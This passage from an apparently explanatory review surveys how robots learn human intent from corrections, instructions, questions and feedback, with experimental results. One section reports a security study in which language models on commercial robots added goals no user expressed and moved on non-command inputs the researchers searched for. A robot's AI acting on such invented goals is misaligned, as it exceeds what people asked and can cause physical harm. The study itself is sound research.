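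The table shows success rates on five real tasks, over 60 trials per entry.

| Method | Pushing a block | Unscrewing a cap | Fitting a gear | Inserting a plug | Routing two cables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 87% | 77% | 38% | 5% | 5% |
| HIL-SERL | 17% | 2% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| ReF-HIL | 100% | 100% | 95% | 92% | 95% |

ReF-HIL reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training. HIL-SERL did poorly in the same comparison, which is surprising because it had perfect scores in its original experiments. Those experiments used different tasks and a different robot, and they gave HIL-SERL at least an hour of training per task. Some of the gap may therefore come from the shorter training time in this comparison, or from how well the ReF-HIL team adapted HIL-SERL's code. The results are good evidence that ReF-HIL learns quickly, but weaker evidence that HIL-SERL can't learn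 these tasks.

Without the human-derived value estimates, ReF-HIL's success at cable routing fell from 95% to 47%. The fence helped in four tasks, but in gear fitting, removing it raised success from 95% to 100% and roughly halved the average run length. Another cable-routing test added a penalty for differing from the reference action inside the fence. After about 70 minutes, success was 45% with the penalty and 90% without it. That comparison used only one training run per version, but it supports using human actions as a guide that the policy can improve on.

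### RECAP: learning from successes, failures and corrections

HIL-SERL and ReF-HIL train small policies for individual tasks. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, Robotics: Science and Systems 2026) applies similar ideas to a large vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. Its method, RECAP, combines demonstrations, the robot's own runs and human interventions.

A person first labels each run as a success or failure. Every step before the last earns a reward of −1, and the last step earns 0 if the run succeeded or a large penalty if it failed. In a successful run, the total future reward is therefore minus the number of steps remaining.

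The developers then train a value function, a network that predicts this total from the robot's camera images and instruction. If the robot crumples a shirt it has just folded, the predicted value should fall because finishing will now take longer. The value function learns from every run, including failures.

To judge a particular stretch of actions, RECAP calculates its advantage, which measures whether things went better or worse than the value function expected:

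A = reward during the stretch + V(afterwards) − V(before).

Suppose the value function predicts that the robot needs 300 more steps. If it predicts 230 after the next 50 steps, the robot has progressed faster than expected, and the advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = 20. If it predicts 280 instead, the advantage is −50 − 280 + 300 = −30.

RECAP compares the advantage with a threshold for the task and adds "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the VLA's prompt. The VLA learns to predict the recorded actions both with and without this label. When people use the robot, the prompt always includes "Advantage: positive". These labels resemble the quality labels in the later π0.7, except that a network assigns RECAP's labels to short stretches of a run.

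RECAP makes an exception for human corrections and always labels them positive, whatever the value function predicts. The 2025 version of *π∗0.6* calls this reasonable if experts always provide good corrective actions. But it also says that even experts can't guarantee consistent interventions, that taking over disrupts a run, and that corrections do little for subtle qualities such as overall speed. Amin and colleagues therefore use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and rely on the robot's own runs for the rest.

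For each task, the developers first fine-tune the VLA on demonstrations. They then collect new runs, update the value function and retrain the policy. They can repeat this cycle, and each retraining starts from the original pre-trained models, which helps prevent the policy from drifting over several rounds. On average, one round takes about 200 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 processor.

They tested RECAP on three kinds of task:

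- *Laundry:* folding T-shirts and shorts, or folding a wider range of clothes. The wider test measured performance on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items.
- *Espresso:* making a double shot with a commercial machine. Dropping the coffee holder or spilling the coffee counted as a failure.
- *Boxes:* folding a cardboard box, attaching a label and placing the box in a crate, all within ten minutes.

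Compared with fine-tuning on demonstrations, RECAP more than doubled throughput (successes per hour) on the wider laundry task and the espresso task, and roughly halved the failure rate on both. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except the wider laundry task. In longer runs, the robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours.

These gains required a lot of experience. Each of the two rounds of box assembly used 600 autonomous runs and 360 with interventions. That would be 160 hours of robot time per round if every run took the full ten minutes. Throughput fell after the first round, then doubled in the second.

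Another experiment targeted a single fault without any interventions. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with its collar centred and facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 autonomous runs, it succeeded 97% of the time. The developers expressed what they wanted through a stricter success criterion, and the value function estimated which actions helped.

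The collar result shows that success labels can teach a specific preference, but it doesn't show that corrections are unnecessary for harder tasks. The box experiments also leave this open, because they don't include a version trained without interventions. On T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues found that removing the autonomous runs made performance worse. They report that the relative value of corrections and autonomous runs varies by task, and that using both generally works best.

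The reward also limits what RECAP can learn about a person's wishes. If a delivery over the laptop counts as a success, the shorter route gets a higher reward than a detour. When a person takes over and goes around the laptop, RECAP labels their actions positive, but it may also label the robot's faster actions over the laptop positive. The training data would then contain conflicting examples of good behaviour. Marking every delivery over the laptop as a failure would help avoid this conflict.

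### When corrections are flawed

Labelling every correction as good is especially risky for humanoids. In *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics, an operator wearing a motion-capture suit and virtual-reality headset takes over a robot with dexterous hands. The operator first has to match the robot's posture, and can't feel what the robot touches. Even skilled operators often hesitate or pull the robot's hands back before fixing the problem.

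A policy trained with HG-DAgger on these interventions performed worse than one trained only on the original demonstrations, and it copied the operators' hesitation. This is direct evidence against treating all human corrections as good examples, although it comes from two tasks on one humanoid.

ROVE divides each run with an intervention into the robot's own attempt, the operator's adjustment period and the successful recovery. It applies the penalty for failure at the end of the adjustment period. The value function treats everything before that point as part of a failed attempt, so the later recovery doesn't raise the value of the original mistake.

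The value function also gives more weight to outcomes that are better than it predicted. Its loss for a prediction error u, the observed target minus the prediction, is

|τ − 1(u < 0)| · u²,

where 1(u < 0) equals 1 for a worse-than-predicted outcome and 0 otherwise, and τ controls the weighting. With τ = 0.9, for example, a better-than-predicted outcome counts nine times as much as an equally large disappointment. The value of a difficult situation then reflects the better recoveries in the data, instead of an average that includes all the clumsy ones. ROVE uses these values to label the operator's actions as well as the robot's, and adds videos of people doing the tasks to show the value function more examples of recovery.

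Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45.0% to 80.0% for erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% for putting bread in a toaster. ROVE also had a higher average success rate than a version of RECAP that used the same robot data and labelled everything after the adjustment period as good. The two methods trained their value functions differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labelling corrections more carefully.

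Another test moved the failure penalty from the end of the adjustment period to its start, which mixes the operator's hesitation into the recovery. Success at erasing the whiteboard fell from 65% to 50%, with other settings unchanged. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the difference is three successes and could easily be due to chance.

A correction may also be reliable in some respects and careless in others. Someone rescuing the coffee may take care to keep the cup level but pay little attention to the angle of the arm's elbow. BEE, from Zhao and colleagues, tries to distinguish the reliable parts of a correction from the careless ones. It leaves the original VLA unchanged and trains a small policy to adjust the VLA's proposed actions. A separate model learns how people tend to correct those proposals, and predicts an average correction and how much corrections vary in each dimension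 of the action.

During reinforcement learning, BEE limits how far the adjusted action a can move from the predicted human correction â. It measures the distance as

ρ = (1/D) Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)² / σᵢ²,

where D is the number of dimensions and σᵢ is the predicted spread of human corrections in dimension i. A difference of 1 cm counts 16 times as much in a direction where corrections typically vary by 0.5 cm as in one where they vary by 2 cm. The policy therefore has to follow the person closely where corrections are consistent, and has more freedom elsewhere.

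When the task was plugging in a phone charger, the spread of corrections varied about threefold across the arm's seven joints, so the weighting, which depends on the square of the spread, varied about ninefold. The table compares BEE with the original VLA and with RLT and DSRL, two other methods of improving the VLA, using the same amount of robot data. RLT also uses human interventions, while DSRL has no direct way to learn from them.

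| Method | Charging a phone | Hanging a snack | Aligning cloth | Placing a bowl (simulated) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original VLA | 90.0% | 0.0% | 36.7% | 28.3% | 38.8% |
| DSRL | 93.3% | 13.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% | 42.1% |
| RLT | 58.3% | 21.7% | 73.3% | 76.7% | 57.5% |
| BEE | 100.0% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 91.2% |

People also controlled the robot for less of BEE's training, averaging 30.5% of steps compared with 49.0% for RLT. The phone and cloth figures cover only the most precise part of each task, so the averages don't measure success at four complete tasks. With about three times as much data, RLT reached 96.7% on the phone task, which suggests BEE's advantage there was mainly in learning speed.

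To test the weighting, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a single limit that treated all dimensions equally. The simpler version matched BEE at charging a phone but did much worse at hanging a snack. This supports the idea that people correct some parts of a movement more consistently than others. But consistent corrections can still be wrong. If an awkward controller makes operators lift the cup too high every time, BEE will treat the extra height as intended. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the predicted variation is less reliable when there are few corrections.

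### Inferring a reusable rule from a takeover

Even a perfect correction shows only what to do in one situation. Someone who steers the robot's cup around a laptop would like it to avoid laptops in other places too. In *OopsieRecover*, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) try to infer the general rule behind a correction. The person takes over, fixes the problem and describes the reason in words, such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". The person also specifies the type of correction, so the system can combine several examples of the same problem.

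A vision-language model identifies the relevant objects and writes a cost function of the form

C = gate × (correction cost + λ × task cost).

The gate is 1 when the rule applies and 0 otherwise. The correction cost measures how badly the robot is breaking the rule, and the task cost, weighted by λ, encourages the robot to keep making progress. In the coffee example, the gate could switch on when the robot holds a cup near a laptop, and the correction cost could rise as the cup moves over the laptop.

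OopsieRecover then checks the proposed rule against the recorded interventions. The score, excluding the task cost, should be higher just before the takeover than during the person's correction. The rule should also trigger before the takeover. If the rule fails either check, the vision-language model revises it.

On later runs, the system finds the same kinds of objects in the new scene and monitors the score. When a rule triggers, the VLA proposes several actions, and OopsieRecover predicts where each would move the relevant objects. The robot then takes the action with the lowest predicted cost. The VLA doesn't change, and the rule affects the robot's behaviour only when triggered.

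Bahety and colleagues tested OopsieRecover with five to eight corrections per task in simulation and three to six on a real robot arm. In the real tasks, the robot completed an average of 61.0% of a task's stages, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method, but it still often failed to finish. OopsieRecover did significantly better than the alternatives in the original setup and in new scenes. When only the objects' positions changed, its advantage over the unmodified VLA was not statistically significant.

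The rules transferred better in simulation than directly imitated corrections did. On the task of placing a mug in a coffee machine, OopsieRecover succeeded in 84% of 25 new arrangements after eight corrections, while an HG-DAgger policy with at least ten corrections reached 28%. In another test, the system learned from one correction to avoid a coffee machine's steam handle. When the researchers then steered the robot towards the handle in ten new scenes, the system detected the problem and prevented a collision every time.

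OopsieRecover receives an explanation in words that HG-DAgger doesn't, so comparing them doesn't isolate how each method uses a takeover. OopsieRecover's rules cover only visible spatial relationships, so it couldn't learn to grip a paper cup more gently. It also needs to identify and track the right objects, and it needs the VLA to propose at least one acceptable action. Even a rule that passes both checks may not be what the person meant. If every correction happened beside a silver laptop, a rule about keeping coffee away from silver objects would fit the recordings as well as a rule about laptops.

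## Language instructions, spoken corrections and questions from the robot

A sentence can tell the robot what a person wants even in places where the person has never corrected it. "Keep the coffee away from my laptop" applies at any desk and names the object that matters. But a sentence gives far less detail than a motion, so the robot has to fill in the rest.

### What an instruction leaves out

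"Bring me the coffee" doesn't specify which cup to take, how fast to move, how hard to grip or what to avoid. A language-model planner, which turns a request into a list of shorter steps, fills these gaps with what it has learned from text about how people usually do things. A vision-language-action model (VLA) goes straight from the instruction to motion, so the missing details come from demonstrations recorded under similar instructions. If the demonstrators mostly took the shortest route, the robot probably will too.

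π0.7, whose quality and speed labels came up earlier, combines the two approaches. Its prompt can contain the overall task ("clean the kitchen"), the next step ("open the fridge door") and pictures of what the robot's cameras should see at the end of that step. Ai and colleagues added the pictures because a phrase like "open the fridge door" doesn't tell the arm how to grasp the handle. When the robot works alone, one model chooses the next step and another generates the pictures from the current camera view.

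These additions make the instruction more specific, but they contain nothing about the particular person. The models that choose the steps and draw the pictures rely on what was typical in their training data. The pictures also show only how a step should end, and a cup on a desk looks the same whether or not the robot carried it over a laptop on the way.

A robot can fill some gaps in an instruction by checking facts for itself. *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026) describes a planner that lists objects the request might refer to, sends the robot to each one and asks a vision-language model about it, for example whether a barrel contains something hazardous. The robot can move an obstacle to get a better view, and the planner revises its plan as it gets more information. This would help a robot find the right cup, but it wouldn't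 reveal whether the person minds the robot carrying coffee over a laptop, because that preference isn't visible in the scene.

### Coaching a robot and rewording its instructions

A person can also choose π0.7's next step, as people did when they talked it through the air-fryer task mentioned earlier. When its only prompt was "load a sweet potato into the air fryer", the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. After several coached runs, Ai and colleagues trained the step-choosing model on the instructions people had given, and the robot could then do the task without a coach. Nobody had to teleoperate it. The coaching taught the robot which steps to take, and the VLA already had the skills to carry them out.

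The wording of an instruction can greatly affect a robot's success rate. In an April 2026 article on BusinessGhana, Lucy Shi, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, described an early air-fryer experiment with a success rate of 5%. The team spent about half an hour improving how they explained the task, and the rate rose to 95%. Shi blamed the poor first result on the team's prompting. The article doesn't give the number of trials or the two wordings, so the figures are best treated as an illustration.

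Even so, they show a problem with measuring how well robots follow intent. A success rate depends on the wording of the instructions as well as on the policy. The 5% alone would wrongly suggest that the robot couldn't use an air fryer, and the 95% alone doesn't show that it would work for a customer who has never practised prompting a robot. A fairer test would collect instructions in advance from people who don't know the system, run all of them, and report how much success varies between wordings.

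Rewording a request is still useful for diagnosis. If a new wording fixes the behaviour, the robot already had the necessary skill and had misinterpreted the request. But the person wanted the same thing throughout the half hour and had to adapt their wording to the robot. A robot that follows intent well should need less rewording.

### Resolving vague requests from gaze and video

People often leave words out because the listener can see what they are looking at. In *HEIR*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded this context in staged household scenes. Seventeen participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and filmed what was in front of them. They made requests in their own words, and an operator controlled a two-armed mobile robot to carry out the requests. The dataset contains 1,836 requests over 38.6 hours.

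The researchers then tested how well a vision-language model, Gemma-4-31B, understood the requests when given different parts of the recordings. The table shows its score for extracting details such as the objects involved, how often it located objects correctly, and how often it got the whole sequence of moving and handling steps right.

| Information given to the model | Details of the request | Object locations | Whole plan |
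|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 59.5% | 20.5% | 30.3% |
| Robot's cameras | 71.2% | 54.9% | 63.5% |
| Robot's cameras and person's view | 74.9% | 71.1% | 72.4% |
| Both views and gaze | 77.2% | 77.7% | 78.1% |

Location accuracy was low with words alone, as expected, because people rarely say where everything is in a request. Adding the person's own view, which can include objects hidden from the robot, improved accuracy. Gaze added another 6.6 percentage points. Marking the centre of the person's view instead added only 0.3, so the eye tracking provided information that the centre of the view did not. In a separate run, giving the model its own interpretations of earlier requests raised the share of correct plans from 76.2% to 81.1%.

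A robot can understand a request and still fail to carry it out. When Zhang and colleagues ran a complete system on a real robot, it fulfilled 5 of 27 requests (18.5%). In separate trials, the navigation model had succeeded 81% of the time and the manipulation model 68%. If a request needs two navigation steps and two manipulation steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing all four is about 31%, even if the robot understands the request perfectly. The participants were also speaking to a robot controlled by a person, and people may phrase requests differently for a less capable robot.

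### Acting on speech that is not a command

A robot that infers unstated requests can also infer one that no one made. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion*, studied this as a security problem in four commercial robots. They measured how often inputs without an explicit command led to physical movement. The rate was 99.7% to 99.9% for Unitree's four-legged Go2 and at most 43.3% for the same company's G1 humanoid.

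The researchers were searching for inputs that would make the robots move, so these rates don't apply to everyday conversation. The Go2 also responds to nearly everything by default. Some owners may like this, so whether a movement is an intent deviation depends on what the person wanted.

Huang and colleagues classified 1,388 cases in which the robot's action did not match the user's intent. In 89.3% of them, the language model had added a goal that the user never expressed. In another 5.0%, it treated a remark as a request. In the remaining 5.6%, it interpreted the user correctly, but other software turned its output into the wrong action. Nearly half of the added goals came from tests in which the researchers had connected Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 to the two Unitree robots, so these percentages don't describe only the products as sold.

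The number of mismatches also depended on the robot's personality setting, ranging from 0 to 140 on the Booster K1 with the same 19 actions available. The fault usually arose in the language model, earlier than in Jang and colleagues' tests with empty instructions, where it lay in the VLA. Such a model is useful as a planner because it fills in what people leave unsaid, so developers can't simply remove that ability. They can require clearer evidence of a request before the robot moves.

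### Combining a remark with a push

A person can also use language to explain a physical correction, such as the earlier push that moved the arm away from both a laptop and the table edge. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues presented a method for this, *QuickLAP*, at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in 2026. The person pushes and speaks at the same time, and the robot uses both signals to update its reward weights.

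The system interprets the remark with two calls to a language model. The model receives the words, the robot's current weights, a description of the scene and how the push changed each feature. The first call produces a mask r, which is 1 for features that the remark concerns and 0 for the rest. The second produces a suggested weight change μ for each feature and a confidence m between 0 and 1.

The update treats each weight as a Gaussian variable centred on its current value, with variance

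v = α(r + ε),

where α sets how far weights can normally move and ε is a small constant. A feature outside the mask has a tiny variance, so its weight hardly changes. The suggested shift counts as a noisy measurement of the true change, with variance

σ² = k(1 − m) / (ε + m),

where k is a scaling constant. High confidence gives a small variance. Combining these with the push and taking the most probable value gives, after some rearrangement,

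θ_new = θ_old + (1 − w) · vΔΦ + w · μ, where w = v / (v + σ²).

ΔΦ is the change the push made to the feature, so vΔΦ is the update the robot would make from the push alone. The result is a weighted average of the updates from the push and the words. The push dominates when the language model has low confidence, and the words dominate as its confidence grows and w approaches 1.

The table shows the change in each weight after the invented push from the previous section, for two different instructions, with α = 2, k = 1 and ε = 0.01. In the first case, the person says "Keep it away from my laptop", and the language model selects only the laptop feature, with a shift of −2 and a confidence of 0.8. In the second, the person says only "Careful!", and the model selects both the laptop and the table edge, each with a shift of −0.5 and a confidence of 0.2. All other shifts and confidences are zero.

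| Feature | Effect of the push | Push alone | With "Keep it away from my laptop" | With "Careful!" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +0.2 m | +0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Distance above laptop | −0.4 m | −0.80 | −1.87 | −0.70 |
| Distance near table edge | −0.3 m | −0.60 | −0.01 | −0.57 |

The specific remark stops the robot from accidentally learning something about the table edge. The vague one doesn't, but it still stops the robot from concluding that path length matters less. Unlike FLEX, QuickLAP can respond to how strongly a person feels, because a request to stay *much* further away can produce a larger shift. But FLEX can add a feature to the list and QuickLAP can't, so the two methods would complement each other.

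In simulation, Abi Nader and colleagues measured the squared error between the learned and true weights after normalising both. For an arm avoiding a block, the error was 0.102 with pushes alone and 0.044 with QuickLAP. Filtering the push with the mask, but leaving out the suggested shift, gave 0.100, so nearly all the benefit came from the shift. Leaving the push out of the final update gave 0.043, about the same as the full method, although the language model still received a description of the push. In a driving scene with a traffic cone and a puddle, the error was 0.594 with steering corrections alone and 0.076 with QuickLAP.

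QuickLAP reduced error by about 21% relative to steering alone when real people did the teaching, compared with more than 70% in the simulations. Fifteen non-experts taught a simulated car using a steering wheel and their voice. The study used driving because controlling a robot arm takes practice. The error was 0.46 with QuickLAP, 0.57 with the language-only version and 0.58 with steering alone, and QuickLAP's advantage over each alternative was statistically significant.

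The full method beat the language-only version with human participants but not in simulation, partly because the participants used different language. The simulated remarks referred closely to the robot's features, whereas people often said things like "move to the right lane", which matched no feature, so the steering correction became more important. The physical context also helped the system interpret some remarks. When one participant pronounced "cone" as "coin", the system worked out the meaning because the scene contained a cone.

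Participants preferred QuickLAP overall. On a seven-point scale, they rated it 3.8 for understandability, compared with 2.0 for steering alone, and 3.5 for collaboration, compared with 2.4. Ratings for ease of use and predictability did not differ significantly. A pilot study with 12 experts and a real Franka arm also found lower error with QuickLAP than with physical corrections alone.

Processing each spoken correction took roughly three to six seconds in these studies, including recording and transcription. By then the robot may already have moved a cup over the laptop, so the person still has to push the robot to protect the laptop during the current delivery. The spoken correction mainly improves the next delivery.

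### When a robot should ask

A robot that is unsure can act anyway, look for more information or ask. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that the choice should depend on whether the action can be undone and how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a robot is 95% sure it has understood, and interrupting the person counts as a loss of 2 points. If a mistake means putting a cup on the wrong coaster, a loss of 1 point, the expected loss from acting is 0.05 and the robot should go ahead. If it means soaking a laptop, a loss of 500 points, the expected loss is 25 and the robot should ask.

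This calculation needs a trustworthy probability, and language models are often confident when they are wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with a system called KnowNo. A language model first writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and its probabilities for the five answer letters become the robot's confidence in each option. Comparing letters instead of whole sentences avoids a bias against longer sentences, which tend to have lower probabilities whatever they mean.

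KnowNo doesn't take these probabilities at face value. It uses split conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from past cases so that errors stay below a chosen rate on average:

1. Collect N past scenarios and record the correct option for each.
2. Give each scenario the score 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct option. A high score means that the model did badly.
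3. Choose an acceptable error rate ε. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. This is the threshold.
4. In a new scenario, keep every option whose own value of 1 − p is no higher than the threshold.

If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person.

With 99 past cases and an error target of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because 100 × 0.9 = 90. Suppose that score is 0.7, and the robot is considering three ways to deliver the coffee. The model gives a probability of 0.55 to going around the laptop, 0.35 to waiting until someone moves it and 0.10 to going straight over it. Their scores are 0.45, 0.65 and 0.90. The first two are below 0.7, so the robot keeps those two options and asks which one the person wants.

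The method assumes that all 100 cases, old and new, come from the same source. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest past score, in which case the correct option stays on the list. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a worse model produces a higher threshold, longer lists and more questions. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5 in a test without the physical robot, KnowNo still met its target, but it asked in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

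For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores each past run by its worst step, so the guarantee covers the whole run. The table shows two tests on real robots. In the first, an arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, with a target of 75% correct plans. In the second, a mobile robot handled ambiguous kitchen requests, with a target of 85%. The comparison method adds options in order of confidence until their total probability passes a fixed level, chosen to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans.

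| Test and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food: KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food: comparison | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food: never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen: KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen: comparison | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen: never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking questions was clearly helpful, and KnowNo needed fewer of them than the comparison method to reach the same accuracy. It still asked in most runs. The researchers had deliberately made the requests to the robot ambiguous, but a household robot that asked this often would be tiresome.

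### What the guarantee does not cover

In the kitchen experiments, KnowNo chose a correct plan in 87% of runs, above its target, but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses, that people answer questions correctly, and that the text given to the language model describes every relevant object. A robot that fails to see the laptop, for example, won't list going around it as an option.

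New cases must also come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. Calibration in a tidy laboratory is little guide to how a robot will do in a cluttered home, and a person's wishes may change after calibration. Collecting new calibration cases takes work. Ren and colleagues took about four hours to label 400 cases for tasks with several steps.

Even when the assumptions hold, the 10% error rate is an average over all deliveries. If laptops appear in 5% of deliveries, the robot could choose wrongly every time one appears and still meet its target. The basic guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. With 99 cases, the true error rate for a given set would typically be within about three percentage points of 10%. KnowNo uses 400 cases and a stricter threshold so that the target holds for 99% of calibration sets.

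Finally, the guarantee counts every error equally, so a wrong coaster counts as much toward the 10% as a soaked laptop. A designer could set a lower error target for dangerous actions, but would first have to identify which actions are dangerous.

### Choosing between questions and takeovers

Asking a question doesn't help if the robot understands the request but can't perform it. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) extends the conformal approach to cover this case. The robot's policy proposes ten action sequences. A learned model predicts the result of each, and a vision-language model describes the results in words. These descriptions become the options, along with "none of the above". If one action remains after the conformal step, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the person. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take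 over and later learns from the correction.

The vision-language model tends to be overconfident, so the method first has it list what the person might mean. Suppose someone asks for a block to go in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten proposed actions put it in the right-hand hole. The model strongly favours that hole without the list, but listing the possibility that the person is left-handed shifts some probability to "none of the above".

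The researchers tested the system on a real Franka arm, with a target of 85%. The table shows the outcomes of 20 ambiguous requests to put a cup in one of two bins. The uncalibrated system is an earlier method that also uses a vision-language model to select actions.

| System | Correct action | Wrong action | Necessary request for help | Unnecessary request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated selection | 50% | 40% | 0% | 10% |
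| With questions | 65% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| With questions, after learning from takeovers | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Wrong actions fell from eight to two when the robot asked questions. Learning from takeovers then increased correct actions, but wrong actions rose to four because the robot no longer stopped for help. With 20 trials, these differences could easily be due to chance, but a success rate alone would not show that correct and wrong actions may have risen together. The final success rate, including 20 clear requests, was 85%.

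People controlled the robot for 6% of steps in the cup task, compared with 10% with HG-DAgger and 16% with a method that requests help when several policies disagree. Yuan and colleagues counted a question as a single step of human effort, which favours a system that asks questions. They also drew the test requests from the same written list as the calibration requests. This satisfies the assumption that calibration and test cases are alike, but it doesn't test how the system handles requests from new users.

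*INSIGHT* (2025) instead looks for uncertainty inside a VLA. It trains a network to use the probabilities of the VLA's successive outputs to recognise when the robot needs help. Detailed labels gave the most reliable results, and coarser labels were a workable substitute. *INSIGHT* uses conformal prediction only as a baseline and concludes that VLAs need methods designed for long sequences of outputs.

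These systems decide about one request at a time, whereas a household robot can remember earlier answers. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Desire Alignment for Proactive Embodied Human–Agent Interaction*, present FAMER, which combines a memory of goal-relevant information with reasoning about what the user wants, and tries to avoid unnecessary questions. In a simulated home, with a language model playing the user, it improved task success and communication efficiency compared with earlier methods. KnowNo's food-sorting test also used simulated preferences, and Yuan and colleagues did not conduct a user study. Simulated users allow many repeatable tests, but tests with them don't measure how many questions a real person would answer before giving up on the robot.

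## When the robot misreads human feedback

Asking a person for guidance helps only if the robot interprets the answer correctly. The same push, choice or word of praise can mean different things, so the robot infers intent using a model of what the person could have done instead, how reliably they choose and what they know about the robot. If part of that model is wrong, even honest and careful feedback can teach the robot the wrong thing.

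### What the person could have done instead

Treating every signal as a choice, as the first section does, makes part of this model explicit. Jeon and colleagues call this approach reward-rational choice, and the table shows how it applies to eight kinds of signal.

| Signal | Options | Behaviour it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two motions shown | The chosen motion |
| Demonstration | Every motion the person could have shown | The demonstrated motion |
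| Push | Every way of displacing the arm at that moment | The planned motion, bent smoothly to include the displacement |
| Off switch | Press it or leave it alone | Stopping where it is, or carrying on |
| Instruction | Every instruction the robot understands | Any motion consistent with the words |
| Praise or scolding | Praise or scold | The robot's motion, or the motion the person had expected |
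| Reward written by a designer | Every reward the designer might have written | What the robot does under that reward in the training environments |
| State of the room | Every state the room could be in | Past human behaviour that would have led to that state |

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the same scheme to six types of feedback, including numerical ratings.

The options a person had when giving feedback matter because they determine what the person's choice rules out. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a person tells a robot not to go into the water. The robot could obey by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have said so, and a robot that considers the other possible instructions can infer this. The meaning of praise also depends on context, because people tend to praise or scold a robot relative to what they expected of it. A robot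 that gives praise a fixed value will misjudge a person whose expectations have risen.

In a comparison, the robot presents the options, so it has the full list. With most other kinds of feedback, it has to estimate which options the person had. Suppose someone demonstrates the straight route over the laptop from the first section's example. If the robot assumes a β of 5 and that the detour was available, its belief that the person wants the laptop protected falls from 50% to 2%. But if a chair was blocking the detour, the person had only one route to show, and the belief should have stayed at 50%.

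### A mis-set β

β, the assumed reliability of the person's choices, can cause similar trouble. The first section showed its effect on a single answer, and one might hope that more answers would correct the error. Suppose the person wants the laptop protected, their true β is 1, and they answer the same question ten times, with each answer independent of the others. They choose the detour 69% of the time on average. The table shows the robot's final belief that the laptop matters, starting from 50%.

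| Answers favouring the detour | Chance of this result | Belief if the robot assumes β = 1 | Belief if the robot assumes β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 36% | 95% or more | Over 99.9% |
| 7 | 27% | 86% | 96% |
| 6 | 21% | 65% | 5% |
| 5 | 11% | 36% | Under 0.1% |
| 4 or fewer | 6% | 14% or less | Under 0.1% |

With these rewards, the detour has a higher expected score whenever the belief is above one third. A robot that assumes a β of 1 therefore carries coffee over the laptop after about 6% of such sessions, and one that assumes a β of 5 does so after about 38%. In many of those cases, the second robot is also nearly certain that it is right.

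Underestimating β does little harm in this example. If the person's true β is 5 and the robot assumes 1, the person chooses the detour at least nine times out of ten in 99% of sessions, and the robot is then at least 98% sure that the laptop matters. Ghosal and colleagues prove a general version of this asymmetry. If the person never errs, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the robot assumes. If the person does err, the probability of their choice under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises.

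Ghosal and colleagues recommend measuring β, which represents how reliably a person's feedback reflects the reward function, separately for each type of feedback. People first give feedback based on a reward function that the researchers have told them, which shows how often they make mistakes. In a study with seven people in a simulated grid world, the researchers deliberately made demonstrations difficult by using slippery controls. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot could choose which type of feedback to request. The study was small and didn't use a physical robot, and the procedure depends on people being able to act on preferences that aren't their own.

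Ghosal and colleagues also found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people are unreliable, even if they are equally unreliable at both. An unreliable demonstrator chooses among all possible motions and often picks one that reveals little, whereas the robot can limit a comparison to two motions that would reveal a lot. This revises an older recommendation to start with demonstrations and use comparisons for later refinement. Several earlier systems had combined the two this way, and Jeon and colleagues' grid-world experiments supported that order, but they assumed every choice was free of error. For someone struggling with a joystick, it may therefore be better to start with comparisons.

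### Biases and mistaken beliefs

Adjusting β can't fully compensate for errors that follow a pattern. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with three biases. Fitting β helped when the people were short-sighted and when they focused mainly on the most intense moments. It didn't help when they were over-optimistic about outcomes, partly because the best-fitting β then varied from one reward function to another. Even where fitting helped, the robot often learned much less than it could have with a correct model of the bias.

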